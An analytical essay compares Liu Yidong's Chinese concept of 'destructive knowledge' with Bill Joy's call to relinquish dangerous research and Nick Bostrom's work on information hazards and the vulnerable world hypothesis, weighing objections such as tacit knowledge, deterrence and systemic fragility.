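# Liu Yidong's "destructive knowledge" compared with Bill Joy and Nick Bostrom

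## What Liu Yidong means by destructive knowledge

Destructive knowledge (致毁知识, *zhihui zhishi*) is a term from the Chinese philosophy of technology for scientific knowledge that people could use for mass destruction. Liu Yidong (born 1961), a historian of science, has studied the subject since the late 1990s and introduced the term in 1999. He works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute for the History of Natural Sciences in Beijing. He thinks a devastating disaster becomes more likely over time because humanity cannot unlearn such knowledge and modern science keeps adding to it.

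Two better-known Western writers took up similar worries at about the same time. Bill Joy, an American computer scientist, called in 2000 for researchers to give up certain lines of work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped found the study of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Liu's category is "major technological risk" (科技重大风险). It covers dangers from science and technology that are grave enough to threaten humanity as a whole, but not natural dangers such as asteroid impacts.

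### The term and its history

Liu (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Huge Scientific Risk and Human Security Crisis"), defines destructive knowledge as the core principles, techniques and other core knowledge that people can use to make weapons of annihilation, or any other product or scheme that leads to devastating disaster. His examples are nuclear fission, the chain reaction, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms) and gene editing. Recombinant DNA and gene editing count even though laboratories use them every day to make medicines and study disease. Liu's criterion is how much destruction the military or malicious use of a piece of knowledge could bring, regardless of whether the knowledge is good or bad.

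Liu thinks this improves on the usual remark that technology is a double-edged sword, which lets each side of an argument cite the effects that suit it. But the resulting category is broad, because he sets no threshold for how much destruction counts or how direct the path from principle to weapon must be. His list includes the chain reaction, which depends on the neutron. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and the word "core" leaves unclear whether his discovery belongs on the list too.

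The Chinese compound joins a character meaning "to bring about" with one meaning "to ruin", so Liu Yidong's 2020 English keywords translate it as "ruin-causing knowledge". The more natural "destructive knowledge" comes from *风险本质与发展转型* ("The Nature of Risks and the Transformation of Development"), by the philosopher Liu Xiaoting (2020) of Beijing Normal University, in the same issue of the same journal. Both translations omit the "can" in the definition, which matters because knowledge of fission harms nobody until somebody builds a bomb. The English for "major technological risk" also varies, from "huge scientific risk" in 2020 to "catastrophic risks of s&t" in 2024.

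Liu dates the concept to 1999, when he published the book chapter "Is the aim of science the pursuit of truth?" In his 2020 article, he cites his April 2000 article in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, a Chinese journal of the philosophy of science, for the definition. He cites a 2002 article in the same journal, on how the growth of knowledge has run out of control, for much of the argument. He credits his 2007 book, *智业革命* (roughly "The Knowledge-Industry Revolution"), with the finer distinctions, such as narrow versus broad and "hard" versus "soft" destructive knowledge. In 2018 he published an article linking destructive knowledge to the failure of scientific ethics.

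Liu has also written for a wider public. In an April 2015 magazine article, *成也科技败也科技* ("Made by technology, undone by technology"), he located destructive knowledge in science itself, the source of innovation. As this knowledge accumulates and spreads, he wrote, weapons and dangerous products multiply and terrorism follows, including terrorism by single individuals. In *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology"), Liu (2024) treated the surge in AI as new evidence that humanity's defences are full of holes.

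### The argument from four premises

Liu asks how anyone could stop the growth and spread of one enormously destructive class of knowledge while the rest of science continues to grow. He bases his answer on four premises.

1. **The benefits of frontier technology cannot offset its harms.** Nuclear medicine, however good, does not make up for a nuclear war, and gene therapy does not make up for an engineered plague. Ordinary technology is different. The hours that people save by searching the internet can at least partly balance the hours they waste on it.
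2. **The growth of knowledge is irreversible.** A government can destroy its nuclear weapons, but it cannot destroy the knowledge of how to make them.
3. **Knowledge tends towards use.** Liu regards research and development as this link turned into an institution. The pull is strongest where the knowledge is most destructive, since a country that holds back fears a beating from one that does not.
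4. **Research feeds itself without end.** Curiosity, the race to be first, competition and capital all drive it, and each result creates new wants as well as meeting old ones. Liu quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, to the effect that scientists find the deep things in nature because it is possible to find them, and not because they are useful.

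If knowledge never disappears and research never stops, the stock of destructive knowledge only grows. If knowledge also tends to be used, and its benefits cannot offset its harms, each addition raises the chance of disaster. Liu concludes that science in its present form offers no way to choose which knowledge it produces, and he gives 26 reasons why destructive knowledge must grow along with the rest. In his view, the odds of a devastating disaster therefore keep rising, and past a certain point the disaster is inevitable.

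Liu says this conclusion holds only under the model of development now dominant in rich countries, which fuses science with the economy, and only if people do not stop the process in time. He is therefore not a fatalist, and much of his later work concerns what should replace the model. His premises do not settle whether odds that keep rising ever amount to certainty.

### How well the premises hold

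The premise about offsetting combines a value judgement with a causal claim. The value judgement is that no number of cures could compensate for the death of everyone who might have needed them. That is hard to dispute for extinction, but it does not settle how large a benefit would justify a very small chance of catastrophe. The causal claim is that the good uses of a technology do nothing to prevent the bad ones, and defensive technology is an obvious difficulty for it. Liu himself lists Project BioShield, for which the United States set aside 5.593 billion dollars between 2004 and 2013, among the signs of a biological arms race carried on in the name of defence. Yet BioShield mainly bought vaccines and drugs against agents such as anthrax and smallpox, which are benefits of biotechnology intended to protect against the harm that worries him.

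Liu Yidong replies with what he calls the law of "high-level blinding" (高位蒙蔽), which holds that less able people cannot see through dangers that more able people create, much as doping tests lag behind the newest drugs. A danger can arise in many ways and from one person's act, but detecting and containing it requires many people to agree. Liu Xiaoting goes further and calls it suicidal to keep using new technology to fix the problems of old technology, which he likens to fighting evil with evil. He reasons that a system needs outside resources to renew itself, so technology cannot rescue itself.

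The doping comparison is fair, but testers do catch athletes, sometimes years later from stored samples. Some defences also work without anyone identifying the attack. A good air filter, for example, stops a virus that no laboratory has described. Defence may well lag behind offence, and in biology it often has, but neither author shows that it must. Liu also sets natural disasters aside, which leaves out a class of benefit that his premise ought to count, because only technology could deflect an asteroid.

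The most interesting objection is to irreversibility, which looks like the safest of the four premises. In "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. They drew on interviews with American weapon designers and on the history of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but took until 1949 to test its own. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1952. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would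 have to reinvent them rather than simply copy them.

A small case of this kind has since occurred. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make one material for an ageing warhead. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. It eventually learned to make the material again. The episode gives some support to both sides, because skills can be lost, but people who know that something once worked can recover them with time and money.

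Liu counts both core principles and core techniques as destructive knowledge, and the objection applies only to the techniques. Techniques depend partly on hands-on skill, which can decay, but the principle of the chain reaction is in physics textbooks and will stay there. MacKenzie and Spinardi's objection therefore allows for delay, perhaps of years, which is a real correction to a theory in which danger builds up without any relief.

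Liu does not discuss tacit knowledge by name in his 2015 or 2020 article. In the later one he praises the philosopher Li Bocong for asking scholars to attend to operational and procedural knowledge, but he does not consider what this might mean for irreversibility. He comes closest to an answer in the magazine piece, where he observes that anyone can download the genetic sequence of smallpox or of the 1918 influenza virus, though for an ordinary person it is so far only letters on a screen. As DNA synthesisers improve, he expects machines to turn such sequences directly into viruses. On that view, the equipment would replace the expert's tacit skill, and the need for that skill would no longer protect anybody. This is a good reply for biology if the machines do become that capable, but it is weaker for nuclear weapons, which also need scarce materials, as Liu often points out.

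The link from knowledge to use is harder to judge, because "tends" allows for exceptions, and there are many. Japan, Germany and Sweden have long had the science for nuclear weapons but have not built them. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969. These cases count against Liu's stronger statement, that states feel most compelled to apply the most destructive knowledge. But he is not much troubled by restraint, because an idea that one country drops remains available to others. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly enlarged its own programme. The United States ground-tested a nuclear-powered engine for a cruise missile in Nevada before cancelling the project in 1964, and Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile of its own in 2018.

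Liu argues that if discoveries lead to uses, anyone who accepts limits on technology must also accept them on science, and control must begin at the source. Many scientists would resist this conclusion, and a common position allows forbidden zones in technology but not in science. Liu's conclusion follows only if discovery and use are closely connected. When it takes decades and an industrial programme to turn a discovery into a weapon, a government can restrict that development instead of the science.

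The premise that research never ends may be true of science as a whole but false of any given branch. Laboratories cannot pursue everything that is possible, and funders turn down most proposals, so people are always choosing which research to do. Liu's claim must be that they choose for profit, priority and military advantage, and that safety loses whenever it conflicts with these. Past pauses in research give him some support. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments, and the work resumed after the Asilomar conference of 1975 agreed on safety rules. Liu's own example is from the end of 2018, when the United States approved hotly disputed experiments that modify avian influenza viruses, after an earlier ban. But the Asilomar pause changed how biologists did the work, and his premise doesn't account for that.

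### Why Liu expects the safeguards to fail

More knowledge means more danger only if humanity's defences fail to keep up, so much of the argument depends on claims outside the four premises. Liu lists ten serious "loopholes" in those defences and concedes that some overlap.

Liu begins with ethics and law, which work tolerably well in ordinary life because a few offenders can do only limited harm. But a scientific discovery has to be made only once, and it then spreads everywhere online, so rules would have to bind every laboratory and every expert in the world. Liu counts 233 countries and regions with differing laws, and also lists the high seas, desert islands, hackers and mad scientists. His example is the first baby born from a "three-parent" technique that transfers a cell nucleus into another woman's egg. The United States did not allow the procedure, so an American team carried it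 out in Mexico, and the child was born in 2016.

Liu also thinks that raising scientists' moral standards would not close the gap. A few irresponsible people would remain, and some would not resist the power over life and death that frontier technology offers. Responsible people can also make disaster possible. Otto Hahn did nothing improper in discovering fission, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Albert Einstein urged the United States to develop the bomb because he feared Nazi Germany would build it first. The Manhattan Project was responsible innovation from Einstein's standpoint, but Liu says it was the height of irresponsibility from the standpoint of humanity.

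The Mexican case shows that researchers can evade a national rule by travelling to another country, but not that a handful of violators can cause a catastrophe, which takes people who are both willing and able. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was willing, and it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Yet its attempts at biological weapons failed, and the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 13 people, a terrible crime but far smaller than the catastrophe Liu has in mind. How long willing groups will lack the ability depends on whether machines take over the skilled work, which is also the question in the dispute about tacit knowledge.

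Liu's statistics are of little help here. He cites a count of 6,152 technological disasters between 1900 and 2006, 92 per cent of them in the last thirty years of that period, but such counts consist largely of industrial and transport accidents, and record-keeping improved over the century. His figures for leaks from American biological laboratories (16 in 2004, 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010) are more relevant, though some of the rise may come from laboratories reporting more faithfully.

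Liu has three objections to mutual deterrence, the idea that no state will attack if it is sure to perish in return. First, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 owes more to luck than to balance, as a series of crises and false alarms shows. Second, biological weapons, nanoweapons and AI weapons spread more easily than nuclear ones because they do not need scarce materials. Third, governments no longer hold a monopoly, because company laboratories, hobbyists and terrorists can all use research platforms open to the whole world. The first objection is the weakest, because near misses show that deterrence is fragile, but deterrence may still have worked on most days. The other two are stronger, because a threat of retaliation does not work against an enemy who has nothing to lose or who cannot be identified, as when a virus escapes.

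The remaining safeguard would be to ban dangerous research in advance, but Liu argues that this runs into what he calls the research-ban dilemma (科研禁区困境). The dilemma extends a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they can, it is too entrenched to change. Liu applies this problem to the earlier stage of research. He starts from the "short bridge" principle, which he takes from cognitive science and which holds that people reach new knowledge only from existing knowledge close to it. Long before a discovery, that nearby knowledge is missing, so nobody can tell that the research should be banned. Once the nearby knowledge exists, the danger is clear, but so many related lines of research lead to the same discovery that a ban cannot hold. The scope of a ban poses a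 similar problem, because nobody will agree to one broad enough to work, and a narrow ban that people would accept would fail.

The history of fission closely fits Liu's account. Before Hahn's result of December 1938, no committee could have known what to prohibit. Within weeks the physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger and urged colleagues to keep their measurements secret, and within months a team in Paris had published anyway.

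A recent case fits Liu's argument less well. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. They judged that the capability was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody pursue it, though some of them had been working towards it themselves. They knew enough about related science to see the danger before anyone had taken the last steps. So there can be a period when scientists can see a danger and still prevent it. Liu's short-bridge principle allows for such a period but implies that it will usually be brief. Whether anyone can use it depends on how many laboratories are close to the goal and whether all of them hold back, which is where Liu's doubts about ethics and law apply.

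## Bill Joy and Nick Bostrom on dangerous knowledge

In April 2000, the same month Liu published his definition of destructive knowledge in a Chinese journal, Bill Joy published a long warning in the American magazine *Wired*. Joy called for less technology, although he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Nick Bostrom published a paper on dangerous knowledge in 2011 that catalogued the ways true information can do harm, and another in 2019 that proposed a hypothesis about where invention may lead. He cites Joy in a footnote to the first paper but not in the second.

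### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). He thought these fields differed from nuclear physics mainly because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a robot that builds robots could keep multiplying after its maker lost control of it.

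Joy also expected many more people to be able to use the new technologies. Nuclear weapons required raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and wrote that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His example of the person to fear came from a Frank Herbert novel, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after the murder of his family and releases a plague.

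The word "alone" is too strong, since making a virus still takes equipment and tacit skill. Joy also got some of his timing wrong. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything from atoms, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. His case is strongest for genetics, where the self-copying organisms already exist and the tools have become much cheaper.

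Joy considered two alternatives before he chose relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The first was to build defences, such as a swarm of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the planet. He objected that the swarm could itself attack living things, as a faulty immune system does. The second was to settle other planets, but this would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them.

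Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. By his account, the United States reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. A rich country that invented them would be arming its poorer enemies. This is a good argument because it appeals to a state's self-interest and doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill.

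Enforcement would be harder because companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and online as well as in laboratories. New protections for intellectual property would make the openness required by inspections acceptable to companies. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered for it. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

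But the 1972 treaty that Joy cited as a precedent had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could break it in secret. The American decision shows that a state can give up a weapon, but not that anyone can check whether other states have done the same. Joy also never listed the experiments he wanted to stop.

### The replies to Joy

John Seely Brown, then the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision for looking at technology and leaving out the people around it. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers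 boycotted them and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

They also thought that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They saw warnings like Joy's as part of how societies adapt. Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and they thought his warning helped prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of Joy's forecasts, but it is a weaker answer to his central fear. The public can stop a company by refusing to buy from it or grant it permits, but someone who wants to release a plague needs neither customers nor permits. Societies also adapt by learning from disasters, which works only if enough people survive the first one. Brown and Duguid's reassurance that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the linguistic competence of a five-year-old no longer holds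 either.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy in a hotel bar in 1998 had prompted Joy's worries, agreed with him about the dangers but objected to giving up whole fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology results from engineers in many industries continuing to make things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave the expertise to the least responsible people, and deprive patients of treatments that the same research might produce.

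Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. They might also build replicators that carry no instructions and must get them from a secure central server that could withhold them. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

Such design rules are far easier to accept than Joy's proposal. They would guard well against accidents but do little against someone who intends harm and ignores them. Kurzweil also conceded that the central server is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions, and biology is where the danger is most real. The two men's positions were closer than their titles suggest. Kurzweil took relinquishment to mean the "wholesale abandonment" of fields, while Joy had written of certain kinds of knowledge and certain technologies.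 By Kurzweil's account, they differed over how narrowly to target relinquishment.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could draw such a line. In remarks collected in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. His argument holds for cars, whose effects are mixed, but it matters less for a technology whose worst use would kill most people, since people can rule that out without weighing every other effect. The futurist Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, raised the problem of enforcement. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Bostrom faced the same problem of enforcement nineteen years later.

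### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information can obviously hurt people too, but he leaves it aside. He sorts the hazards first by the form in which the information travels, and three of his six forms bear directly on weapons:

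- **Data hazard.** The details themselves are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Merely showing that a bomb works also helps others, who then know that the effort can succeed.
- **Attention hazard.** The facts are already public, but talking about them tells an enemy which ones matter. If a country's defence planners talk mostly about viruses, they suggest to an attacker that viruses are worth trying.

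Warnings about a weapon can draw an enemy's attention to it, and this seems to have happened with al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom points out that censoring a book often gains it more readers, and that an enemy who discovers a secret will assume it is valuable.

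Bostrom's second classification sorts hazards by the kind of harm and covers much more than Joy does, including blackmail, embarrassment and spoiled film endings. The category closest to Joy's fear is the "development hazard", in which progress in a field gives people new powers that turn out badly, whoever their enemies are. Bostrom names the physics that led to Hiroshima and warns that biology may now be in a similar position. He also counts medical advances that save infants, since these might lead to overpopulation, so calling something a hazard is not an argument for stopping it.

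Bostrom classifies these harms in the paper but says he won't try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing. He ends with two possible attitudes and does not choose between them. Scholars could give up their unqualified devotion to truth and ask which research deserves support, as he notes Joy had argued. Or they could stay loyal to free inquiry because allowing exceptions would weaken a fragile and valuable norm. He notes that this second argument itself appeals to an information hazard.

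### The urn and the easy bomb

In his bolder 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

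Bostrom illustrates a possible black ball by changing one fact of physics. On 12 September 1933 Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report that nuclear energy was "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

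In this story Szilard first tries to keep the discovery quiet. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. So he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Some of the physicists who have lost their jobs guess the reason, and a few of them tell their friends. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery.

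Next the government tries to remove the materials. It cannot abolish metal, and although it can ban glassmaking, broken glass lies everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy one city after another. In the better ending, a brutal police state survives without glass or electricity. In the worse one, society collapses until nobody can put a bomb together, but people could use the knowledge again once society recovers.

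The thought experiment shows that such a technology is conceivable, and that secrecy, bans and control of materials could all fail against it. Szilard could not have known on his walk how hard the bomb would be to build. But the story cannot show that a black ball exists, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

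### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would now be more than 1.2 billion people. Bostrom estimates that this is over twice the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

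He deliberately sets this bar below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how people are governed. He thinks even firm opponents of surveillance or world government might accept them to avoid losses on this scale.

Bostrom calls the world's present state the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot watch their people closely enough to stop every serious crime before it happens. No reliable authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

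Bostrom distinguishes four ways a world like this could be vulnerable. The easy bomb is his example of Type 1, where destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. If each of *n* people independently has a small chance *p* of committing such an act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent for a million capable people and over 99 per cent for five million. A weapon that is harder to make can still create this vulnerability if a single use is terrible enough. A small nuclear device that took five semi-skilled people a year to make might not threaten civilisation, but a germ that took the same effort and could kill billions would.

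In Type 2a ("safe first strike"), the danger comes from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to attack. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because submarines were hard to find, which made attacking first unattractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have expected to survive, and fear of each other could have pushed both towards war.

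In Type 2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the harm adds up even if none of them is powerful. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

Type 0 ("surprising strangelets") is an accident in which a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroys the Earth. Analysts give this a negligible chance, but analysts make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo bomb and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Before the first atomic test in 1945, their colleagues had relied on a calculation, which proved correct, that the bomb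 would not set fire to the atmosphere.

### Four responses, and Bostrom's doubts about them

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first, restricting technology, is close to Joy's proposal, and Bostrom uses the same word for it, relinquishment. He thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He finds limited restrictions more sensible. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier way to make a nuclear bomb. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defences arrive first if possible.

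The second response is to change what people want. This could help when only a few governments hold the dangerous power, but it does little about Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would take one willing user or thousands to devastate civilisation, so halving the number of willing users would rarely determine whether the devastation happens.

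Bostrom puts more weight on preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. The tag's Orwellian name is intentional. When software detects suspicious activity, an officer looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Global governance would prevent states from attacking one another or refusing to police their own territory.

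He thinks these two together would protect against most vulnerabilities. Type 0 looks like an exception because, by his definition, the people responsible would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated. They would mistakenly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a world government could make the same mistake.

Bostrom says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not recommend building the panopticon, and he says he has not weighed that reason against all the opposing ones. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try something better. For the near term he suggests milder steps, such as running background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored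 companies.

However, Bostrom resists the compromise of waiting until a particular danger appears, because a surveillance system would take years to build, and a blogger might explain how to turn a new discovery into a weapon within days of the discovery's publication. He suggests the system could be built in advance and left mostly switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who decides to switch it on.

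### Objections to the vulnerable world

The most serious objection is the danger of tyranny. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that a surveillance system, once built, would be hard to dismantle and too tempting to misuse. Bostrom answers that engineers might design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic after an attack.

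Neither answer settles the matter, partly because in 2011 Bostrom had counted new and permanent forms of totalitarianism, possibly worldwide, among the gravest existential risks. The devastation in his 2019 hypothesis could leave most people alive and able to rebuild, whereas a permanent world tyranny would by definition allow no recovery. So on his own scale, the remedy could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. The case for it depends on how likely devastation and tyranny each are, which he doesn't estimate.

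In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's working paper that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that policy based on extreme cases goes wrong, as law does when courts base it on unusual ones. His first point is an objection to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable, which Bostrom's paper does not make. A black ball could also arrive without any trend before it. But that makes the hypothesis very hard to test, since "at some point" sets no date by which it would have failed.

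The urn is easier to criticize. People who keep drawing balls without putting any back will eventually draw them all, so a single black ball makes disaster look inevitable. But real inventions affect one another. For example, a vaccine that exists before a germ does can turn a black ball grey. Bostrom accepts much of this. He suggests imagining balls whose textures give a clue to their colour, and elastic bands that drag some balls out along with others. He also allows that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable. These changes make the model more realistic, and they make the order in which people pursue inventions matter a good deal.

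In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim replaces Bostrom's urn with a robot, representing civilisation, that explores dangerous ground in search of rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to Bostrom's black ball, but it may also dig so much that the ground gives way. Harmless inventions could likewise pile up until civilisation depends on so many of them that one failure brings down the rest, without any single technology being to blame.

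Manheim's basic model is a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, independently of the others, the whole fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *Fᵢ*). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system of ten parts has a nearly 10 per cent chance of failing that year, and a system of a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. Manheim uses farming as his example. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and when these fail, they fail for many farms at once.

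Manheim says his hypothesis assumes that engineers will keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, that society will not become so rich that spare capacity costs almost nothing, and that some weaknesses will stay hidden until they cause a failure. He acknowledges that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The crash exposed the kind of hidden, shared weakness he has in mind, but technicians had nearly all the machines running again within about a week.

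If Manheim is right, Bostrom's main remedies miss part of the problem, because policing would not prevent a collapse that nobody intended. Spare parts, backups and simpler designs would help more. Other researchers have continued this line of work. For example, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) connects it with the study of tipping points and societal collapse.

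## Where the three disagree, and what would decide it

Liu, Joy and Bostrom all think that some knowledge could let people devastate civilisation, that nobody can unlearn it, and that scientists' good intentions are not enough protection. There is no evidence that Liu took these ideas from the other two, or they from him. His term is slightly older than Joy's essay.

Liu's 2020 article discusses Bostrom's work on existential risk, but not Joy, information hazards or the vulnerable world paper. The abstract of Liu's 2024 article mentions neither Joy nor Bostrom. Zhu Xiaohu translated a 2018 draft of the vulnerable world paper into Chinese, but that doesn't show that Liu read it. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that all three were thinking about the atomic bomb and worrying about biology.

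### Liu's criticism of Western research

Liu calls Bostrom's classification of existential risks masterly and his work perhaps the most influential in the field. But he complains that Western researchers study asteroids and engineered plagues together, although the two differ in kind. He also concludes that a global catastrophe is probable, and dismisses as a cliché the view, which he finds in the work of Seth Baum and Grant Wilson, that one would be terrible but is improbable.

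Liu also objects that these researchers overlook the gaps in existing safeguards and accept the present economic model. His example is a 2017 report on diplomacy and governance by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, which he attributes to Bostrom's team. He says the report recommended more cooperation, better management of global risks and a commitment to protect humanity's future. He criticizes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who founded the theory of the "risk society" in 1986, for treating climate change as the greatest risk without looking for a worse one.

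Most of this does not apply to Bostrom's 2019 paper, which came out nine months before Liu's article. The paper is almost entirely about technology, and in it Bostrom hypothesizes that devastation is extremely likely unless the world changes. He also examines the usual safeguards, including secrecy, deterrence and control of materials, and finds that none is a general solution.

It does not apply to *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, either. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes at about one in 10,000. He had to study both natural and technological risks to show how much greater the technological danger is, and his result supports Liu. Wilson is also an odd target, because his 2013 article proposed international rules to bind scientists and oversee scientific publications,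 much as Liu's own plan would.

The complaint about economics is stronger. Bostrom pictures researchers reaching into the urn "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations", but he doesn't ask whether different rewards would make them reach less. Ord recommends new institutions and more spending on safety, but he doesn't recommend changing the economic system.

### Producing, spreading or using knowledge

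Liu thinks the danger begins when somebody produces the knowledge. He writes that a laboratory can lock up a virus but not the knowledge of how to make one. Joy also wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, but mainly because so many people would be able to use the results. In 2011 Bostrom wrote about the spread of information, and in 2019 he wrote about who can use a technology and what would stop them.

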